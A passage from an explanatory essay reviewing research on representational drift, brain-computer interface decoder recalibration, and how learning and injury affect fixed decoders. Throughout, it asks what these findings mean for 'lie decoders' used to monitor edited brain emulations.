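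Peters and colleagues, by contrast, found that motor cortex drifted about as fast as the other three areas. The two findings may be compatible, because one concerns how cells relate to movement and the other how they relate to a place in a maze. So a brain area may not have a single rate of drift. None of these experiments measured drift in how cells relate to anything like honesty or a value.

### Is it really the code that changes?

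The code may have appeared to drift because the mice slowly changed how they ran. Small details of movement affect activity all over the brain, so such a change would look like drift even if each neuron's relation to behaviour stayed the same. An eLife reviewer raised this objection to the paper by Rule and colleagues. The reviewer also argued that because so few neurons are active at once, a multi-day decoder probably just relies on different neurons on different days, which would make its success "very nearly a mathematical necessity".

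eLife at first rejected the paper, partly because the main result came from one mouse and had no suitable model of random drift for comparison. Rule and colleagues appealed. They extended the analysis to four mice and added the comparison with simulated random drift. The simulated activity was as sparse as the real data, which answers the point about sparseness. They also reported that the mice's performance and movement were stable, apart from some variation between sessions and a slight slowing in one mouse. That is weaker as an answer, because it covers only the behaviour they tracked.

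Driscoll and colleagues had already partly separated changes in behaviour from changes in the neural code. For each neuron, they fitted a model that predicted its activity from the mouse's running, position, trial type and reward. If only the behaviour had changed, a model fitted in the first week should still predict the neuron's activity in the fourth when given the fourth week's behaviour. But the predictions got worse over time and were eventually no better than those of a model that ignored behaviour.

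The robotic arm used by Peters and colleagues recorded the mouse's position, velocity, acceleration and the force it applied. Behaviour changed much more at some places in the maze than at others, while neural activity drifted at a similar rate everywhere. Removing the part of the drift that these measurements could account for lengthened the drift's time constant only from 9.5 to 11.4 sessions. But the researchers moved the reward from the left side of the maze to the right after the tenth session, so the task wasn't quite constant. The measurements also don't capture arousal or what a mouse expects to happen.

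Recording error could also mimic drift, since confusing one cell with its neighbour would look like a change in the cell. Ziv and colleagues estimated that they aligned images to within a micrometre, while the closest cells were at least 6 micrometres apart. Returning place cells also kept the same fields, which is further evidence that the researchers were tracking the right cells. But they acknowledge that their method could miss isolated spikes, so a cell that looked silent may still have been firing a little.

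I would be more cautious about one claim by Peters and colleagues, that drift is coordinated across the cortex.

In sessions where one area's code had changed more than its usual curve predicted, the other areas' codes tended to have as well, with an average correlation of 0.66. But all four areas were imaged under the same microscope, so slightly blurred images in one session would lower the similarity in all of them at once. The reported checks for this finding cover behaviour and early learning, not image quality.

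The experimental set-up also seems to matter. In *Place Cells in Head-Fixed Mice Navigating a Floating Real-World Environment*, mice with their heads held still explored a circular track over eight days. Among cells that remained place cells, many had fields that moved, whereas in Ziv and colleagues' mice the fields mostly stayed in place. A moved field is worse for a fixed decoder than a silent cell, because the cell's activity is now evidence for the wrong place.

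Researchers also disagree about whether drift is a change in the code at all. Keinath and colleagues point out that a mouse's tenth visit to an enclosure differs from its first, if only because the mouse has been there nine times before. The changing activity might accurately represent the passage of time, recent experience or continued learning. *Hippocampal ensemble dynamics timestamp events in long-term memory* gives evidence against continued learning as the cause, because the difference between the codes for two well-known environments stayed constant over the experiment. But Keinath and colleagues found that the codes for their two familiar enclosures became more distinct, and they suggest learning as a possible reason. Drift makes a position decoder less accurate whichever explanation is right. If a lie decoder failed, what the failure meant would depend on the explanation, because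 the person might be thinking about something new or thinking the same thing with different neurons.

### One region can affect another's drift

Parts of the hippocampus drift at different rates. The review *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* describes an experiment by Mankin and colleagues, who recorded place cells in the same box over two and a quarter days. Firing rates in CA1 grew steadily less like those in the first session, and they changed more than rates in the neighbouring area CA3. Within a single session, however, CA3 changed more.

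GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2025), in *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, found that drift in CA1 fell markedly when they inhibited granule cells in the dentate gyrus during animals' repeated visits to familiar virtual environments. The dentate gyrus is a part of the hippocampus upstream of CA1, and researchers think its granule cells help an animal tell similar experiences apart. So drift in CA1 doesn't come only from unreliability in CA1's own neurons.

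In an emulation, editing one region could therefore change how quickly a decoder of another region goes out of date. Checking that the edit hadn't touched any neuron the decoder reads wouldn't rule this out, and, as with an edit to the plasticity rules, a test immediately afterwards might not reveal it either. The experiment showed a reduction in drift, and it is a guess that some other change to the dentate gyrus would increase it.

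GoodSmith and colleagues also found that drift happened mostly around the transitions between episodes, rather than continuously during them. If human drift works the same way, a decoder might lose more accuracy over ten short conversations than over one long one, and the decoder's age in days would be a poor guide to when it needed checking.

### An emulation that drifts without an edit

If Schons is right that any viable emulation must include plasticity, an emulation would probably drift by itself. This isn't certain, because nobody has settled what causes drift, and the builders might leave the cause out. Running an emulation faster would also make it drift faster. At ten times the speed of a living brain, an emulation that drifted like the mice in the figure-of-eight maze would go through their 33-day time constant in just over three days. The rate in a human brain could be quite different.

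If a lie decoder performs badly a month after an edit, the edit may be responsible, or the decoder might have failed anyway. With an emulation, operators could find out by running a test that neuroscientists can't run on a living brain. They could copy the emulation before the edit, leave one copy unedited, give both the same experiences, and test the decoder on each. Any decline in accuracy on the unedited copy would show how much to expect from drift alone. The comparison would be imperfect because the two copies might react differently and so come to have different experiences. It would also require known lies and known truths from both.

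Operators might want to prevent drift by switching plasticity off, but that is itself a drastic edit, since the person could presumably no longer form lasting memories. Activity might still change, because mood, arousal and recent events could affect which neurons fired. A decoder fitted while plasticity was on would also need retesting after it was switched off.

A gentler option would be to restore the emulation to a saved state before each conversation. The decoder would always start with the brain it was fitted to, but the person would lose everything learned since the save. This might be acceptable for a short interview. An emulation with a job or friends would have to go on learning, so its operators would have to keep recalibrating the decoder.

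## How do brain-computer interfaces keep their decoders accurate?

People with paralysis already depend on decoders that lose accuracy and need recalibration. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, Harrell and Card describe the decoders Casey Harrell uses. He has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and he can't reliably move his mouth or hands. When he tries to speak or move a cursor, his motor cortex still produces distinctive activity, even though the command doesn't reach his muscles. Four grids of tiny electrodes record this activity, and decoders turn it into words and cursor movements.

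Brain-computer interfaces read intended movements, which are properties of the mind. In that respect, their decoders are more like a decoder that detects lies than one that reads a mouse's position in a maze.

### Changes in the recording and changes in the brain

Decoders lose some accuracy for reasons unrelated to the neural code. *Stabilizing brain-computer interfaces through alignment of latent dynamics* (Karpowicz, Ali and colleagues, 2025) lists electrodes shifting within the tissue, electrodes malfunctioning, cells dying, and the body reacting to a foreign material. If an electrode moves and picks up a different neuron, the decoder multiplies the new neuron's activity by a weight meant for the old one.

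An emulation has no electrodes, so its operator wouldn't have these problems unless someone deleted neurons or changed their order in the files.

Other causes lie in the brain and could carry over to an emulation. *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* (Wilson, Stein and colleagues, 2025) lists physiological changes in single neurons and variations in what the user is doing among these causes. According to the paper, a neuron's average activity can change within minutes, while its preference for particular movements more often changes over days. An interface records the combined effect of all the causes, and nobody can say exactly how much each contributes to the decay. The rates below therefore don't measure representational drift alone, and a decoder's accuracy might decay more slowly on an unedited emulation.

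### How quickly a cursor decoder decays

Wilson and colleagues measured the decay in a man known as T5, who had a spinal cord injury and took part in BrainGate2, a clinical trial of implanted interfaces. He had two 96-electrode grids in the part of motor cortex that controls the hand, and used them to move a cursor to targets in 73 sessions over five years. The researchers fitted a linear decoder to each session and tested it on other sessions. Each decoder had one set of weights for horizontal speed and another for vertical speed.

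They distinguished two kinds of change. In a baseline shift, an electrode's average activity rises or falls, but its response to each direction of movement stays the same. The decoder then adds an unwanted constant velocity to everything the user does, just as an edit might add the same amount to every score of a lie decoder. Wilson and colleagues modelled the output as

decoded velocity = *c* × intended direction + **b** + noise

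where *c* is the strength of the user's push when the target is far away and **b** is the unwanted constant. The size of **b** divided by *c* averaged 0.24 on fresh data from the same session. For sessions one to two weeks apart, the median was about 0.79. At that level, a user pushing directly against the bias with full effort would move the cursor at only 21 per cent of the proper speed. Wilson and colleagues call control under these conditions almost impossible.

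The second kind is a change in tuning, where an electrode's signal starts to favour a different direction or to respond more or less strongly. This can rotate or weaken the signal. The median angle between two decoders fitted to the same session was about 41 degrees, and it rose to 71 degrees for sessions one to two weeks apart. Much of the 41 degrees is presumably fitting noise, so 71 degrees overstates how much the tuning had changed. The loss of accuracy is easier to interpret. With baseline shifts removed, the share of variation in the intended direction that the decoder could predict (its R²) fell from 0.39 to 0.21.

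Wilson and colleagues mention an analysis of monkey recordings in which fixed linear decoders worked consistently for hundreds of days. They suggest that neural signals may be less stable in humans, or just in T5.

An emulation's operator could read every neuron, but this wouldn't stop a fixed decoder's output from weakening if each neuron's tuning drifted randomly and independently, as in a simple model by Wilson and colleagues. If a fraction *α* of the original tuning remains, the output shrinks on average to *α* times its original strength, however many neurons the decoder reads. The variance around that average is proportional to 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of neurons. So if half the tuning is gone, a decoder reading 100 neurons and one reading a million both lose half their signal on average, but the loss is more predictable with a million. Larger populations helped more in the mice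 studied by Rule and colleagues, where decoders needed smaller corrections as the population grew, but the drift in those mice wasn't random.

Another option is to put larger electrodes on the surface of the brain, where each one adds up the activity of many thousands of neurons. Wilson and colleagues say these signals tend to be more stable than those from implanted grids, and cite a patient with a brainstem stroke who used them to control a cursor for roughly a month. However, they give less precise control. An operator could imitate this in an emulation by summing the activity of large groups of neurons before decoding it. But if some neurons in a group became more active during a lie and others less, the changes could cancel out and erase the signal.

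### Getting the right answer from the user

Resetting the averages can correct a baseline shift, but a change in tuning requires either new weights or a map from the new activity back to the old. Methods for finding these weights or maps differ mainly in where they get the correct decoder output.

| Method | Source of the right answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cued targets | An instruction that the user follows | Routine practice, often daily |
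| Inferring the target after a selection | The user's own choice | One person, 29 days |
| Inferring the target from the cursor's path | The user's continued effort to reach it | One person, 28 days |
| Realignment | The assumption that behaviour keeps the same distribution | Monkeys, up to 95 days |
| Text corrected by a language model | The regularity of language | One person, 403 days |

In ordinary supervised recalibration, the computer displays a target and the user tries to move the cursor to it. The label at each moment is the direction from the cursor to the target, and a fitting procedure finds new weights that predict this direction from the neural activity. Wilson and colleagues give an example from T5 after his tuning had changed greatly. The old weights gave an R² of −0.016 even after they corrected the averages, slightly worse than guessing the average direction every time.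 New weights gave an R² of 0.53.

This works well, but users can't do anything else with the interface in the meantime. Karpowicz and colleagues say users may have to go through the process once a day or more.

Jarosiewicz, Sarma and colleagues avoided the interruption by working out the labels afterwards, as they describe in *Virtual typing by people with tetraplegia using a self-calibrating intracortical brain-computer interface* (2015). Suppose the cursor wanders across an on-screen keyboard before the user brings it to B and selects it. The program assumes the user was aiming at B all along, and labels each moment before the selection with the direction from the cursor to B. After enough selections, it refits the decoder. According to Technology Networks, a participant known as T6 typed whole paragraphs while the decoder calibrated itself, and she paused and restarted the interface herself.

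*Retrospectively supervised click decoder calibration for self-calibrating point-and-click brain–computer interfaces* extends the method to the decoder that detects clicks. The study reports that T9, a participant with ALS, typed freely in 11 sessions over 29 days without stopping for a calibration task.

These labels come from the user's choices. If the user selects the wrong letter, the program labels the whole path wrongly, although occasional mistakes should do little harm among many correct selections. Very poor control is a worse problem, because a user who can hardly select anything gives the program few labels when they are needed most.

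Wilson and colleagues' method can also learn from movements that don't end in a selection. It divides the screen into a grid of possible targets and uses a statistical model, called a hidden Markov model, to infer which target the user has in mind as it changes over time. The model works from noisy observations of the cursor's position and the decoder's velocity output. It calculates the most probable sequence of targets and a confidence level for each moment. These targets serve as labels for refitting the decoder, and labels with higher confidence get more weight.

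Combining observations can produce an accurate label from an inaccurate decoder. Suppose there are two possible targets, equally likely at first, and each decoded movement is twice as probable if the user is aiming at the left target as at the right. After one movement, the probability that the target is on the left is 67 per cent. After five such movements, it is 97 per cent (odds of 32 to 1), provided the errors are independent and the user hasn't changed targets.

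The method also worked on recordings of another participant, T11, as he wrote emails, browsed the web and read e-books. Wilson and colleagues used these recordings to refit his decoder, then tested it on separate tasks with known targets. With less than about 20 minutes of data, the method generally did better than the version that relied on selections alone. With more data, it came closer to the performance of a decoder fitted with true labels but didn't match it.

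### Realignment without labels

Realignment leaves the old decoder's weights unchanged and tries to transform the new activity to resemble the old. One method, factor analysis stabilization, reduces each day's recordings to a few main patterns of joint activity. It then finds a rotation that aligns the new patterns with those from the day researchers fitted the decoder. This step doesn't require knowing what the user was trying to do.

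But the result is right only if the user does much the same mix of things on both days. Suppose the program resets only the averages, and the user spends the first day moving the cursor equally in all directions. On the second day, the user makes 70 per cent of movements to the right and 30 per cent to the left, all at full speed. The true average is now 40 per cent of full speed to the right. The program subtracts this as if it were a baseline shift, so the cursor moves left whenever the user wants it to stay still.

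Wilson and colleagues compared their method with factor analysis stabilization and a neural-network version of realignment called ADAN, using pairs of T5's sessions. They restricted one comparison to 239 pairs where resetting the averages already worked fairly well. On those pairs, all three methods had median scores around 90 per cent of what a decoder refitted with true labels achieved, compared with 78 per cent for resetting the averages alone. All three did badly when the tuning had rotated a long way, and seemed to fail completely beyond about 90 degrees.

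Several small changes might be easier to correct than one large one, so the researchers tested daily recalibration in a simulation matched to T5's signals. After 60 simulated days, a user with the original decoder took an average of 9.6 seconds to reach each target. With daily supervised recalibration, the average was 1.5 seconds. The hidden Markov model matched this, and recalibration using labels inferred from selections took 1.8 seconds. Daily realignment was about half as fast as supervised recalibration, and in some sessions the simulated user had no useful control.

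Realignment's errors accumulated because each day's map built on the previous ones. If every map were off by an independent random angle of about 5 degrees, the typical error after 60 days would be about 5 × √60, or 39 degrees. In another simulation, Wilson and colleagues started with decoders that were off by at least 70 degrees. The methods that inferred targets removed this initial error, which realignment couldn't do, although more data could stop it from adding much new error.

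The results differ because the simulated user steers towards the target and compensates when the cursor goes the wrong way. As long as the user has some control, the cursor eventually reaches the target, which can be inferred from the cursor's path. In the earlier comparison of recorded sessions, nobody could respond to the faulty decoder's output, and the hidden Markov model failed along with the other methods.

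T5 then tried the methods over 28 days. The hidden Markov model gave him the fastest control throughout, while realignment often did no better than a fixed decoder with its averages reset. With the fixed decoder, T5 took 6.8 seconds per target on day 14 but 3.6 seconds on day 28, apparently because his neural activity had moved partly back towards its original pattern. A decoder that fails one week may therefore partly recover later without anyone repairing it.

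Wilson and colleagues suggest that symmetry may help explain the difficulties with realignment. Suppose a user moves equally often in eight evenly spaced directions, and the average activity for each direction forms one point on a circle. Turning the circle by 45 degrees puts every point where its neighbour was. A program comparing only the overall shapes would score this as a perfect match, yet the decoder would get every direction wrong by 45 degrees. Electrodes with stable responses could show which match is right, but T5 may have had too few of them.

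Karpowicz and colleagues' method, NoMAD, gives realignment more information by including how neural activity changes over time. On the first day, they train a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one moment to the next, to reproduce the recorded activity and its changes over time. They then fit a decoder that predicts movement from the network's internal states. On a later day, they keep the part of the network that models these changes fixed and train an additional alignment network on the new recordings. They train it to match the means and covariances of the internal states to those from the first day, while ensuring that the whole model still predicts the new neural activity well.

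One test of NoMAD used 20 recordings made over 95 days while a monkey pressed with its wrist to move a cursor in eight directions. Accuracy did not noticeably decline over the three months and was much higher than with factor analysis stabilization or ADAN. NoMAD also did better than both on recordings of a reaching task made over five weeks. These tests used existing recordings, so no monkey was controlling anything with the realigned decoder. The task also stayed the same within each series of recordings, so it was fairly safe to assume that the distribution of behaviour did not change.

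NoMAD depends on a second assumption, that the patterns underlying movement stay stable while what the electrodes record of them changes. An edited emulation reverses this, because the operator can observe the activity perfectly but the mind itself has changed. Realignment could still work if the edit had only rotated the activity. But if the edit had made the person lie more often, forcing the new activity to match the old distribution could hide the change the operator was looking for.

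### Using language to correct the decoder

In *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Fan, Hahn and colleagues (2023) used language models to produce their labels. T5, the same man as in the cursor experiments, tried to write sentences by hand while a neural network decoded his activity into letters. Language models then turned the letters into the most plausible sentence. If the decoder produced "a cop of tea", for example, a language model would probably change it to "a cup of tea". The program used the corrected sentence as the label to retrain the decoder before T5 began the next sentence. This took about nine seconds. To stop the decoder from adapting too closely to a few new sentences, the program mixed them with examples from earlier days.

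T5 used the system in 15 sessions over 403 days. On average, 6.16 per cent of the words were wrong with recalibration, compared with 26.51 per cent without it. About ten sentences were enough to recover most of the lost accuracy. T5 was copying sentences from a screen, so the researchers always had the true text to check against, but the recalibration program didn't use it.

Fan and colleagues also reran the recordings from days 28 to 228 with other methods. Retraining with language-model labels gave an error rate of 3.68 per cent, close to the 2.05 per cent with the true text. Factor analysis stabilization hardly helped, getting 23.03 per cent of words wrong compared with 23.15 per cent without recalibration. They think handwriting may involve too many independent patterns of activity for that kind of realignment.

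The language model was essential. When the program trained the decoder on its own uncorrected output, 19.2 per cent of letters were wrong, against 4.8 per cent with the full method. When the researchers retrained only the decoder's input layer, which can rotate, stretch and shift the activity, and left the main part unchanged, the error rose to just 7 per cent. So a fairly simple map could undo most of the change in T5's recordings, provided that something outside the decoder supplied good labels.

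Those labels are biased towards what people usually write. The test sentences came from the Brown corpus, a collection of published English prose, where a language model's guesses should be fairly good. If someone used rare names or private jokes, the program might "correct" them and then train the decoder to repeat the mistake. The method also wouldn't carry over easily to lies, since "The safe is empty" is equally good English whether or not the speaker believes it.

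### Nearly two years of use at home

In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) report on Harrell's use of his implant for speech and cursor control. The study's *Peer Review File* (2026) records more than 3,800 hours of use on 444 days, the last of them nearly two years after the operation. For roughly the first nine months, he could use the system only with a researcher present. After that, his carers connected it each day and he used it whenever he wanted.

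Harrell rated 53.3 per cent of his 183,060 decoded sentences as completely correct. He corrected another 12.9 per cent, rated 26.1 per cent as mostly correct, and called the remaining 8 per cent or so incorrect. The ratings were strict, so "cat" instead of "cats" counted as a mistake. The speech decoder did better in structured tests, where it got 99.2 per cent of words right, according to Vidal's *Une interface cerveau-machine utilisable à domicile de manière autonome*, a French medical news article.

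The speech decoder needed little or no daily recalibration, but the researchers updated it from time to time and replaced it with a different kind of neural network around day 600. The cursor decoder needed calibrating every day, for about ten minutes in total.

Harrell's signals seem to have been fairly stable. For each day, the researchers listed how much the signal at each electrode changed between rest and speech. On three of the four grids, the lists had a cosine similarity above 0.6 even when the days were more than 18 months apart (1 would mean identical proportions, and 0 no overlap). But this measures only which electrodes respond to speech in general, and an electrode could keep responding just as strongly while changing which speech sounds it distinguished.

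The decoder also sometimes detected speech and produced nonsense sentences when Harrell was asleep or very tired, an error unrelated to long-term decay. The researchers used gaps in his eye-tracking data to identify these periods and counted 3,714 such sentences, compared with 139,364 sentences when he was alert. In a separate session, they confirmed that the overall strength of his neural signals changed with how awake he was. An edit that affected an emulation's arousal could presumably cause similar errors even if it didn't change the speech areas.

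When Harrell is awake, he can reject a wrong sentence because he knows what he was trying to say. Nobody else can be sure what he meant, but the researchers can reasonably accept his ratings, since he has little to gain by approving words he didn't intend.

### A user who wants the decoder to work

When a decoder misreads a cursor movement, the user sees the error immediately and wants to correct it. This allowed the simulated user to restore a decoder that was off by 70 degrees.

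A decoder of honesty or values has no such user. If an edited emulation no longer disapproves of cruelty but the decoder still indicates disapproval, there is no visible error like a misdirected cursor, and the operators can't check the value directly. They could show the emulated person the decoder's output and ask whether it was correct, as Harrell's system does after each sentence. But someone whose values had changed in a way the operators would object to might not want to correct the mistake.

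## What do learning and injury do to a decoder fitted beforehand?

Unlike an edit, drift is unintentional. The closest thing to an edit in a living brain is an experiment in which researchers change something specific, such as the task or a patch of tissue, and compare the activity before and after.

### Changing what a monkey's neurons do to a cursor

In *Neural constraints on learning* (2014), Sadtler, Quick and colleagues recorded from 85 to 91 electrodes in the motor cortex of two monkeys. At the start of each session, they fitted a decoder that let the monkey move a cursor to any of eight targets using only its neural activity. Then they replaced it with a different decoder and left the monkey to relearn the task.

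Neurons in the same circuit share inputs, so their activity tends to rise and fall together. About ten patterns of joint activity accounted for most of this shared variation. These patterns span a space called the intrinsic manifold. The original decoder estimated how strongly each pattern was present and converted the estimates into a cursor speed. Some replacement decoders used the same ten patterns but changed how each one moved the cursor. Others changed which neurons counted towards each pattern, so good control required combinations of activity the monkey didn't normally produce.

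The monkeys generally regained good control within a session in the 42 sessions where the familiar patterns were enough, but made little progress in the 54 that required new combinations. The two kinds of replacement decoder were equally disruptive at first and made similar angles with the original decoder, so the size of the change can't explain the difference.

The researchers then restored the original decoder. It worked as well as before when the monkey had learned little, but control was briefly worse when the monkey had learned the new decoder, because the original now decoded the monkey's activity incorrectly.

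The same group then studied how the activity changes during this kind of learning (Quanta Magazine, 2018). *Cortical preparatory activity indexes learned motor memories* (Sun, O'Shea and colleagues, 2022) describes the strategy as "reassociation", in which the brain keeps its existing patterns and links them to different movements. Suppose the original decoder moves the cursor right when pattern A is strong and up when pattern B is strong, and the replacement swaps the two. After learning, the monkey produces pattern B to go right. The original decoder would decode this as an attempt to go up, and the pattern would not look unusual, because the monkey had often produced it before.

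Whether that reading is wrong depends on what the decoder is supposed to measure. The monkey may have learned that aiming up now moves the cursor right, so the decoder correctly identifies its aim but not its goal. A lie decoder could have the same problem. If it detected the effort of inventing an answer, and the person later took up improvised comedy, it might start to flag their improvised lines as lies.

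With longer practice, the brain can produce new patterns of activity. Sadtler and colleagues suspected that monkeys would need several days to learn the harder decoders, and *Selective modulation of cortical population dynamics during neuroprosthetic skill learning* cites interface studies in which skilled control required new patterns of activity over time. Iwama, Zhang and Ushiba (2022), in *De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns*, report that the manifold also changes shape in people, although they recorded from the scalp, where each sensor picks up large numbers of neurons at once.

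New patterns are a different problem for a fixed decoder, because its training examples contained nothing like them. Learning could cause two neurons that had always responded identically to respond differently, as the edit did in the earlier example. The decoder's output would then depend on an arbitrary result of the fitting procedure.

*Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* reports simulations in which freezing the part of a decoder that picks out the patterns hurt performance, even though the part that reads them could still adapt. If this holds for real brains, retraining only the decoder's final weights after an edit might not be enough.

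A person can become more skilled without becoming harder to decode. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* describes T18, a man with tetraplegia who typed by attempting 30 different finger movements. With practice, his speed rose from 30–40 characters a minute to 110, while decoding accuracy stayed stable. But the researchers recalibrated the decoder every day, so we can't tell from his case how a fixed one would have performed.

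### The trace that learning leaves behind

In *Learning leaves a memory trace in motor cortex*, Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at what happens when the original decoder returns. In 43 sessions, three monkeys used a familiar decoder, learned a new one over several hundred trials, then returned to the familiar one. The new decoders were the easier kind, which relied on existing patterns of neural activity.

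When the monkeys went back to the familiar decoder, their activity still differed from what it had been before they learned the new one. Because a decoder is a formula, the researchers could apply the new decoder to activity recorded while the familiar one was driving the cursor, and calculate how fast it would have moved the cursor towards the target. In 218 of 344 cases (eight targets in each of 43 sessions), the activity suited the new decoder better than it had before the monkey learned to use it. For one target the improvement was 14.5 millimetres per second, with no detectable change in progress under the familiar decoder. Losey and colleagues call this improvement a memory trace.

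In those 218 cases, the trace lay mostly in the familiar decoder's null space, and the part that affected its output was too small to distinguish from zero. The familiar decoder worked slightly less well than at the start. The monkeys took longer on average to reach the target in 296 of the 344 cases. Losey and colleagues attributed this to tiredness and to the monkeys having had enough rewards. The trace was at least as large in the other 48 cases, so it probably didn't slow the monkeys down.

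This result is only limited encouragement for fixed decoders, because the monkeys could see the familiar decoder's errors on the screen and correct them. They got no such feedback from the new decoder once it was out of use, and its output did change. Suppose the familiar decoder reads only pattern A and a second decoder reads the sum of A and B. If learning leaves A at 10 and raises B from 0 to 4, the familiar decoder's output stays at 10, but the second decoder's rises from 10 to 14. If a person never sees a lie decoder's output, learning could shift that output in the same way.

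Showing the person the decoder's output might therefore help keep the decoder accurate. According to *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, motor cortex settled into a stable pattern of activity when the researchers held the cursor decoder constant, even if they had shuffled it so that it no longer resembled natural control. But a subject can also use feedback to learn to control the output. Daie, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, found that mice learned within minutes to change the activity of a chosen neuron for a reward. A person rewarded for low lie scores might learn to produce them without becoming more honest.

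### Learning to push against a force

The monkeys in those experiments were learning to use a decoder, whereas Sun and colleagues studied the more ordinary task of reaching with an arm. Two monkeys moved a handle towards 12 targets. Then, on reaches to one target, a device began pushing the hand sideways, with more force when the hand moved faster. The monkeys learned to push back. The researchers recorded preparatory activity, which occurs in motor and premotor cortex just before a movement begins.

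Using trials from before the learning, they had found a two-dimensional part of activity space that predicted the force of the coming movement. This was in effect a force decoder fitted beforehand. As the monkeys learned, the activity for the trained target rotated towards the pattern for a neighbouring target, on the side towards which the hand would need to press to resist the push. The decoder accurately predicted the new forces from this rotated activity.

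A decoder fitted to identify the target from the same two dimensions would have done worse, because it would have misclassified the trained target as its neighbour more and more often. Testing could not have distinguished the two decoders before the learning, because each target was paired with its own force.

Sun and colleagues also found that activity shifted along another direction, by a similar amount for all 12 targets, including those for which the monkeys' movements hadn't changed. The force decoder would have missed this shift because it was at right angles to the force-predicting dimensions. It was at right angles partly because the researchers subtracted any part of the shift that fell within those dimensions, but they report that this part was consistently small.

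If a decoder did give weight to the new direction, the shift would add roughly the same amount to every score and leave the threshold in the wrong place. After the device stopped pushing, the monkeys gradually returned to their old movements over hundreds of trials, and the force-related activity rotated back, but the uniform shift remained. An emulated person who seemed to have returned to normal after learning something could likewise still have altered activity.

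The shift appeared only during preparation, and activity during the movement returned to its old patterns. Two decoders reading the same neurons moments apart could therefore perform quite differently. The shift also depended on the type of learning. When the researchers rotated what the monkeys saw instead of pushing their hands, the monkeys reused existing patterns and no uniform shift occurred.

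Even an improvement in the neural code can disrupt a fixed decoder. In *Learning-Induced Improvement in Encoding and Decoding of Specific Movement Directions*, Paz and Vaadia (2004) trained monkeys on a similar task with rotated visual feedback. Afterwards, motor cortex neurons carried more information about the direction of movement, and their activity changed more steeply from one direction to another. Like an increase in gain, such a change could cause a lie decoder to produce more false alarms.

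Some learned codes last. Kim, Daie and Li tracked motor cortex through much of a mouse's life as the animal learned to lick in particular directions in different task contexts. They write, in an abstract reproduced by Carboncopies (2025), that the brain stores learned actions in combination with their context, which protects old memories during new learning. A decoder fitted in one context might therefore keep working for months in that context but fail in another.

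### Burning a patch of hippocampus

Gonzalez, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Persistence of neuronal representations through time and damage in the hippocampus*, damaged the tissue they were recording. They had implanted small microscopes over area CA1 in mice that ran along a 1.5-metre track for sugar water. The microscopes lit the tissue with blue light for calcium imaging. In three mice, the researchers turned the light up to its maximum, five to ten times the level needed to see the cells. They report leaving it on for at least half an hour, on one side of the brain only.

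The next day, most of the neurons in view were firing in synchronised bursts that resembled a seizure. This activity lasted 2 to 10 days. More cells than usual seemed to respond to particular places, but their responses were very unstable.

To measure stability, the researchers compared pairs of sessions and counted the cells that kept the same preferred running direction. They included place cells and "end cells", which fire while the mouse waits at the end of the track. Before the damage, an average of 42 per cent of cells kept their preference from one session to another. The figure fell to 13 per cent during the abnormal activity, then recovered to 47 per cent. But only 20 per cent of cells kept their preference between sessions before the damage and sessions after the recovery.

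So the code became as stable as before, but most of it had changed. A decoder fitted after the recovery could presumably have worked about as well as the old one once had. The old decoder would have had to rely on the minority of cells that still responded in the old way. A test during the bursts would have underestimated both decoders.

The damage may not explain all of the change. In undamaged mice that spent ten days away from the track, only about a quarter of cells kept their preferences, not much above 20 per cent. The extent of the injury also seems to matter. The researchers couldn't match the worst-affected mouse's cells again for over a month, and its code resembled the original less than the other two mice's codes did. With only three injured mice, these figures are rough.

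Gonzalez and colleagues also saw a far more orderly change, unrelated to injury. In a third of sessions, about 85 per cent of the place and end cells reversed their preferred direction, on both sides of the brain at once, while their fields kept the same position relative to the reward. The mice behaved much as before. A decoder of distance from the reward would still have worked, but a decoder of left and right would have been wrong most of the time.

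Injury elsewhere in the nervous system can leave a neural code in place. *Stability of motor representations after paralysis* reports that in NS, a paralysed woman using a brain-computer interface, the activity for different fingers was organised much as it is in able-bodied people. This organisation changed very little over weeks of use, even though she knew which fingers the decoder confused. Nobody had recorded her neurons before she was paralysed, so the paper could compare her code only with other people's, not with her own from before the injury. The result suggests that losing the use of a signal is less disruptive than damage to the neurons that carry it.

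### Following mood through a treatment for depression

None of these codes has much to do with a person's state of mind. The closest human case is probably the decoder in *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation* (Alagapan, Choi and colleagues, 2023), a study of people with severe depression that other treatments hadn't relieved. Surgeons placed electrodes in the subcallosal cingulate, an area deep in the front of the brain, and a device stimulated it continuously for 24 weeks. Nine of the ten patients improved substantially. The device also recorded the combined electrical activity of the surrounding tissue, and the recordings from six patients were usable.

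The researchers trained a neural network on data from five patients to distinguish weeks 1–4, when all five were ill, from the last four weeks, when all five had recovered. When tested on a patient left out of training, the network had an average AUC of 0.87. The researchers then reduced the difference it had found to a single score, which matched the patients' condition on a standard clinical rating scale in over 90 per cent of weeks.

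The sixth patient, whose data weren't used in training, was a harder test. This patient was well at the start of the 24 weeks, then relapsed and later recovered. The score agreed with the clinical scale in 75 per cent of weeks. It indicated a relapse in week 12, but the scale didn't until week 17. Alagapan and colleagues interpret this as an early warning. They may be right, but one patient isn't enough to tell how often such warnings would be false.

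This decoder worked across a large change in mental state, but it wasn't fitted beforehand. Its training data included labelled recordings from both illness and recovery, and an operator wouldn't have the equivalent recordings from both states before making an edit.

A decoder built only on the early effects of treatment could have become badly inaccurate. In previous studies, brief stimulation during surgery reduced beta activity, a rhythm of roughly 13 to 30 cycles per second. Alagapan and colleagues found that in all five patients, low-beta activity on the left side was below its pre-treatment level in the first four weeks and above it in the last four. If a decoder had used the early fall to equate less beta with a better response, it would have wrongly indicated a worse response by the end of treatment in the patients who had recovered.

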